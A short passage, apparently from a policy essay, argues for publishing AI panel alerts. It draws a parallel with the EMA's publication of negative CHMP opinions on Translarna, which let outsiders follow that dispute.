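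The record of the older agencies most clearly supports the Future of Life Institute's earlier proposal to publish alerts. Outsiders could follow the dispute over Translarna because EMA published the CHMP's negative opinions, including those the Commission had sent back. If the AI panel had sent an alert about the Hugging Face attack in August and the Office had closed it two weeks later, the public record of the panel's first six months could look the same as it does now.
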